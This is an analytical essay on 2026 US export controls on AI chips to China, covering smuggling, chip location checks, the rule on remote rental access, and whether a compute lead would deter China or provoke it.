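American officials have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers, on suspicion of smuggling some of its Nvidia chips into China. The government has reportedly wanted to blacklist the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). None of these reports describes a charge or an official finding against Megaspeed. Smuggling by such a company would be hard to detect from sales records, because a data center company has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips. Only a visit, or a signal from the chips, would show whether they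 were still there.

Together these cases make Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents more plausible, though they can't confirm it. The estimate is at least six times the number of licensed H200s that had probably reached the mainland by November 2026. The Strategy's appendix proposes counting the high-end chips in unknown locations, and by that measure smuggling was a much bigger failure than the H200 licences.

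One argument for the sales is that licensing could reduce the number of untracked chips. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler, and BIS learns the buyer's name. This had little chance to happen in 2026, because Beijing kept most licensed H200s out. The argument is also weaker for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy under licence. Even for licensed chips, BIS would have to keep checking where they are, because its record of where each chip first went becomes less reliable as a guide to its location every year.

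### Making chips report their location

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. In an optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives the reply one millisecond later, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away. The same exchange with a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The check also needs a secret key inside the chip to sign the reply, or another machine in Singapore could send the reply instead.

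For H200s sold legally to China, such a location check would not detect a chip moved across Beijing, but it could usually detect one moved to North Korea, Iran or Russia. If a new owner disconnected a chip and it stopped responding, officials would also have a reason to ask the buyer where it was. The Strategy focused mainly on terrorists and pariah states, so a location check on licensed chips would have served its purpose well, and BIS could have made one a condition of case-by-case review in January.

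In December 2025 Nvidia said it was building optional software that data center operators could install to monitor their chips. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The location feature was to come first to Blackwell chips, which are better able to prove their identity than Hopper chips, while Nvidia looked into options for older generations. The H200, a Hopper chip and the most powerful chip that China could legally buy, would therefore not have it at first. Because the feature is voluntary, it can help an honest company find its own missing chips but is of limited use against smugglers, who would not install it.

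The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with its location verification. In early December 2026 the bill was still part of the defence package that Congress had yet to pass. Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about tracking features in the H20, and the bill would give it another reason to reject American chips.

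### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, American law largely allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia. BIS controlled chip shipments, and had told cloud companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules because they shipped nothing to the customer.

On November 19, 2026, a rule took effect that extended the controls to rented computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or the other countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H200s. It also equals about 220 of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H200s could perform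 about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly a ninth of Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a modest commercial service without the supplier needing a licence, but far too little to train a leading model.

The rule makes it hard to evade this limit by splitting an order. Data centers that share work count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer that rents the chips and trains or provides models for a Chinese company. A company might still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. It could use them to run many copies of a finished model, but training one large model would require linking the sites, which would put them over the limit.

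Suppliers must find out who owns a data center's customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a violation if the data center will not provide enough information. Companies can rent chips without a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show to users, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. That exception could be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model the next day.

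The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports every month. The reports must identify the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, the number of chips and the date (National Law Review, 2026). These reports are much closer to the Strategy's register of chips than anything the January rule requires after an H200 reaches China, although they record shipments and do not track each chip afterwards.

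Data centers that already provided large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule has already led Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to cancel a $150 million contract to lease B300s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC had halted some shipments to Chinese customers, because the rule also tightened controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips to Chinese designs.

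Earlier in November, Nvidia had tried a milder limit, telling data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia probably chose that number because BIS's position was that a licence was already necessary when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Nvidia's limit would have let Chinese customers rent 49,000 of the chips at a site with 100,000 Blackwells, whereas under the new rule they need a licence for anything over about 220 B300s.

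### Whether BIS has the authority

The legal basis of the November rule is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the export and transfer of goods, software and technology, but a chip rented remotely stays where it is. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale points out that this support seems to assume BIS needed a new law.

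BIS answers that the rule regulates the chip, not the service. Its regulations have long treated a change in an exported item's user or purpose within a country as a transfer, which can require a licence. BIS says that a data center in Malaysia changes its chips' purpose if it starts using them for a Chinese developer. This is a reasonable reading of "transfer", but it would give BIS some control over the customers of any data center that uses American chips. BIS told cloud companies for years that it had no such control.

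The argument is weakest for data centers that were already serving Chinese companies when the rule took effect. They have not changed anything, so there is no new transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition the 90-day license would lift. BIS also asserts that some past arrangements were already illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "significant but contestable". An operator in Singapore or Brazil may comply anyway, because BIS can cut off its supply of new chips without first winning in court.

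The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The new rule is stricter on small orders. WilmerHale reports that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence as a low-volume order, though one limit applies to shipments and the other to access. The repeal also ended a programme under which foreign data centers could earn a general authorisation to receive chips by accepting security requirements, regular reports and visits. That programme had come closer than any other existing arrangement for exporting AI chips to the inspections the Strategy recommends.

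### Selling chips while restricting rentals

By late November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to rent more than about 750 H200s abroad, while BIS had approved the sale of up to 75,000, a hundred times as many, to each of several Chinese companies. The two policies are less contradictory in law than they seem, because buying even one H200 requires a licence and BIS reviews applications for both purchases and large rentals case by case. But the administration presented the January rule as opening up sales and the November rule as closing off rentals. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on November 20 that "the remote access has been curtailed" and that sales of older chips needed no further restriction.

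Favoring sales over rentals is backwards if the aim is to know where chips are and who uses them. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter suggested renting chips rather than selling them, because the supplier keeps control of rented chips. An operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer that turns out to be a front, while a company that sells an H200 to a buyer in Beijing has no easy way to turn it off.

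Renting out chips also has problems as a way to track them. An operator such as Megaspeed may be part of the deception, a customer may hide its owners, and nobody can recall a model once the customer has downloaded it. Chips rented out in Malaysia could also be smuggled to China, as others in Southeast Asia allegedly were. These risks are good reasons for the reports and customer checks in the November rule, but they do not explain why officials were more lenient about chips inside China.

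The two policies fit together much better as an attempt to limit the quality of the chips available to Chinese companies. Under the January rule, those companies could buy only Hopper chips, but they could rent Blackwells in Malaysia, which undermined the gap between generations that Trump said would keep the sales safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule a similar purpose, to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. It also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Some of the mismatch may therefore exist because different officials made the two decisions.

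## How near superintelligence is and what a lead in computing power would buy

The H200s that China bought in 2026 will still be running if superintelligence arrives in two years, but not if it takes decades. Contrary to the premise of one argument for the sales, AI progress did not stall in early 2026, but there is no clear sign yet that AI is speeding up its own development. More computing power makes AI better, though with sharply diminishing returns. The United States has perhaps ten to sixteen times as much computing power as China, and its best models are about half a year ahead. Nobody has direct evidence on whether a longer lead would make either country safer.

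### Whether AI hit a wall

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rose from 142.7 to 156.2 in the year to February 26, 2026. That day, Brookings published the claim that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with only modest gains on some benchmarks, but by June 9 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training had improved by 6 points a year.

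Progress in mathematics was faster still. FrontierMath is a set of problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best models solved about 10 percent of them at the start of 2025 and about 25 percent by October. On the hardest tier, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. In November, thezvi wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The claim is extraordinary and the account is secondhand, but the argument that AI progress has not stalled does not depend on it.

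Brookings had better support for its claim about the source of the gains. Bengio and colleagues found that the improvements of 2025 had come largely without larger training runs. But the commentary used the wall to argue that superintelligence was not close, and whether AI improves through bigger models or better training makes little difference to that argument.

### Whether AI has begun to improve itself

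The Strategy mainly warns about AI that does AI research, because progress could then speed up without limit. The laboratories say they are moving towards this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security noted that among tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the intern's successes had still needed human intervention.

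Outside tests show weaker results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it, which is a serious weakness for research because it requires learning from failed experiments.

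If AI research were already compounding, the capabilities index should be curving upwards, but through June 2026 it fitted a straight line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167 in September, about two points above the line but well inside the range of 162 to 171 that Epoch AI had projected for the next record. A single score above the line is not enough to show a curve. A straight line can still mean rapid change in practice. Epoch AI also tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, and that trend looks straight only on a logarithmic scale. Steady progress on such a scale means that task length doubles every few months.

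Forecasts of what comes next are decades apart:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder.
- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, as of July 2026.
- The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for AI that beats top professionals at every mainly non-physical job was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 2047.

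These forecasts are of three different events, none of which is superintelligence as the Strategy defines it. The institute also warned that, judging by recent benchmarks, its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to give the early dates some weight, though Clark works for a company that benefits when people believe them. An official deciding on chip exports can't rule out either end of the range.

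### What a 95 percent correlation can show

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that computing power drives AI, and they cite as evidence a correlation of "over 95%" between the compute used to train a model and its performance. In their chart, the correlation is 96.5 percent for models trained with about 10^22 to 10^25 operations, a thousandfold range.

One of the two studies they cite is Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. It estimates training compute as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The study then reduces each model's benchmark results to one score, the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. Finally,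 it compares the score with the logarithm of *C* within each family of models, meaning models one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. The points fell close to a straight line, and compute accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation.

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a correlation between compute and capability across all models would prove little by itself. Comparing models within a family mostly removes this problem, because the methods stay the same while the scale changes. The within-family results are good evidence that more compute makes a given developer's models better. They are weaker evidence about how two competing developers compare, because Ruan and colleagues also found that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

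The score rises with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, so doubling a model's compute moves it only a tenth of the way along the chart's thousandfold range. Compute outweighs every other factor over the whole range, but when two developers' compute differs by a factor of two or three, a better recipe can easily decide which model is stronger.

The correlation therefore supports the point Hendrycks and colleagues used it to make, that withholding chips would cripple rogue actors. A terrorist group with 100 chips has a thousandth as many as a developer with 100,000. But China trails the United States by a factor of only about ten, and it has some of the world's best engineers to make up the difference.

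### How far behind China is

The table compares each of four Chinese models from 2026 with the first American model that scored at least as high on Epoch AI's index. The author calculated the lags from the release dates.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 27 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
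| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 11 | 146.2 | o3, April 2025 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 24 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

GLM-5, which Zhipu reportedly built with only Chinese chips, was ten months behind the frontier. Moonshot's models were much closer, but Moonshot faces accusations that it trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Two companies are too few to show that the chips made the difference. DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag, reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), was three to six months, which is shorter than the index's estimate.

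Part of the disagreement over the lag comes from how people measure it. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the American model scoring just above it gives a shorter lag than comparing it with the one just below. For Kimi K3, the two methods give 4.4 and 5.3 months, and Epoch's trend line gives 5.1.

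Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. For models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, it gives an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the four-month figure probably understates how far behind these models are.

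Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 went further and declared that the gap "has effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported, because the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March. That percentage means very little because it compares scores on a scale with no natural zero, like the one used to rank chess players. The scores, 1,503 and 1,464, come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A difference of 39 points means that voters would choose the American model about 56 percent of the time. People asking everyday questions may also not notice which model is better at hard ones. When American and British evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3 on hacking, they found it significantly weaker than the latest American models, according to Heffernan.

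### Why the lag is so short

A half-year gap is small given how much less computing power China has. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 times, and Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* at around 10.

Part of the explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimated that a sixteenfold advantage in compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

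Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites another estimate by the institute, that chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth. Chinese models are therefore poor evidence that export controls don't matter, since developers built many of them while chips were getting past the controls.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to Transformer. After the November 2026 rule on rented chips, Martin Lau of Tencent admitted that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba said his company's shortage could get worse for two years. Both were explaining disappointing news to investors, which is a reason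 to discount their claims a little. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, was much more confident in June. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) discussed a lag of up to nine months.

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time the H200 sales could have gained China. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. The 900,000 H200s that the January rule seemed to allow would have increased China's stock of computing power by a little under half, gaining it less than two months. The 100,000 or so that probably reached the mainland would have gained it about a week. Losing every rented chip would set China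 back by one to two months. These figures assume that Chinese companies would use the new chips as they use their existing ones, and the 13 months is itself an estimate.

Two months would matter by the standard of David Sacks, the administration adviser who defended the H20 sales. According to 80,000 Hours, he has also said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

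### Whether a lead deters or provokes

Supporters of denial want the longest lead they can get, but mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) implies that a large one would provoke sabotage.

Delaney splits that theory into three premises and gives his odds for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
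3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25 percent, his estimate of the chance that deterrence works as the theory predicts. The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks, and a 17 percent chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses. The premises also affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

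Chips matter most to the first two premises. In Delaney's account, the danger to China comes from the size of the gap, regardless of who reaches superintelligence first. If China expects to copy each American advance within months, it has no need to attack. But it would need enough chips to run the copies, so denying it chips would remove its peaceful alternative to sabotage. This is the best reason to think that denial could provoke an attack.

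The size of the gap would depend on whether AI research speeds up. At the current pace, a seven-month lead is about 8 points on Epoch's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and no government would go to war over that. But if the leader automated its research and progress became ten times as fast, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider a modest case, seven months would be worth almost six years of progress at the current pace. A lead that had been harmless could then frighten Beijing within weeks.

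Critics doubt that China would attack even then. Delaney collects objections from researchers at the RAND Corporation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his own Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and adds some himself. A missile strike on American soil could start a nuclear war. China would also have no obvious moment to strike, because computing power grows gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is a single unmistakable event. Even superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese warhead, which would leave China able to retaliate. And influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might not anticipate it.

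Defenders of the theory can answer some of these objections. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, and the uncertainty still deters it. China could also begin with cyberattacks, which are already common, and show its limits by escalating slowly. These answers make cyberattacks plausible, but they give much weaker support to the idea that China would bomb a data center.

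If MAIM's critics are right, the case for denying China chips gets stronger. China would be less likely to attack over a chip shortage, and the United States could trust less in its threats to stop a Chinese bid for superintelligence, so it would have to rely more on keeping China short of computing power. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, selling chips would be less dangerous, because Washington could disable whatever China built with them, and a wide American lead would be more dangerous, because China would be more likely to attack. Anyone who rejects MAIM but wants to sell China chips needs to explain what else would restrain China.

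Two loose precedents from the nuclear age support the critics' view. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. But superintelligence could perhaps disarm a rival in one blow, which the first atomic bombs could not do.

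Denying China chips is also meant to give American companies room for caution. Dario Amodei has argued that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so the lead should be as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She argues that American anxiety about China depends more on impressions than on benchmarks, which have shown China behind all year. If she is right, Washington would use a longer lead to stay ahead rather than to slow down.

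A more modest use of a lead is to prepare defences. Transformer argues that even seven months would let the government and companies fix weaknesses before other countries' AI can exploit them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers can use, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If a Chinese model can find the same flaws half a year later, Firefox's developers have half a year to fix them. This benefit doesn't depend on superintelligence or on China being hostile. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so China's lag is also roughly the time before terrorists can have the same tools. In this way, holding back China's AI would serve the Strategy's aim of keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors.

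No direct evidence settles whether a lead in computing power would deter China or provoke it, because no country has come close enough to superintelligence to test either prediction. The closest evidence is that Beijing kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland in 2026. A government that expected to lose its power to American superintelligence within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing also answered the November rule on rented chips with only protests and trade threats. It has so far treated computing power as a matter of trade and industry, though that could change quickly if American AI began to improve itself.
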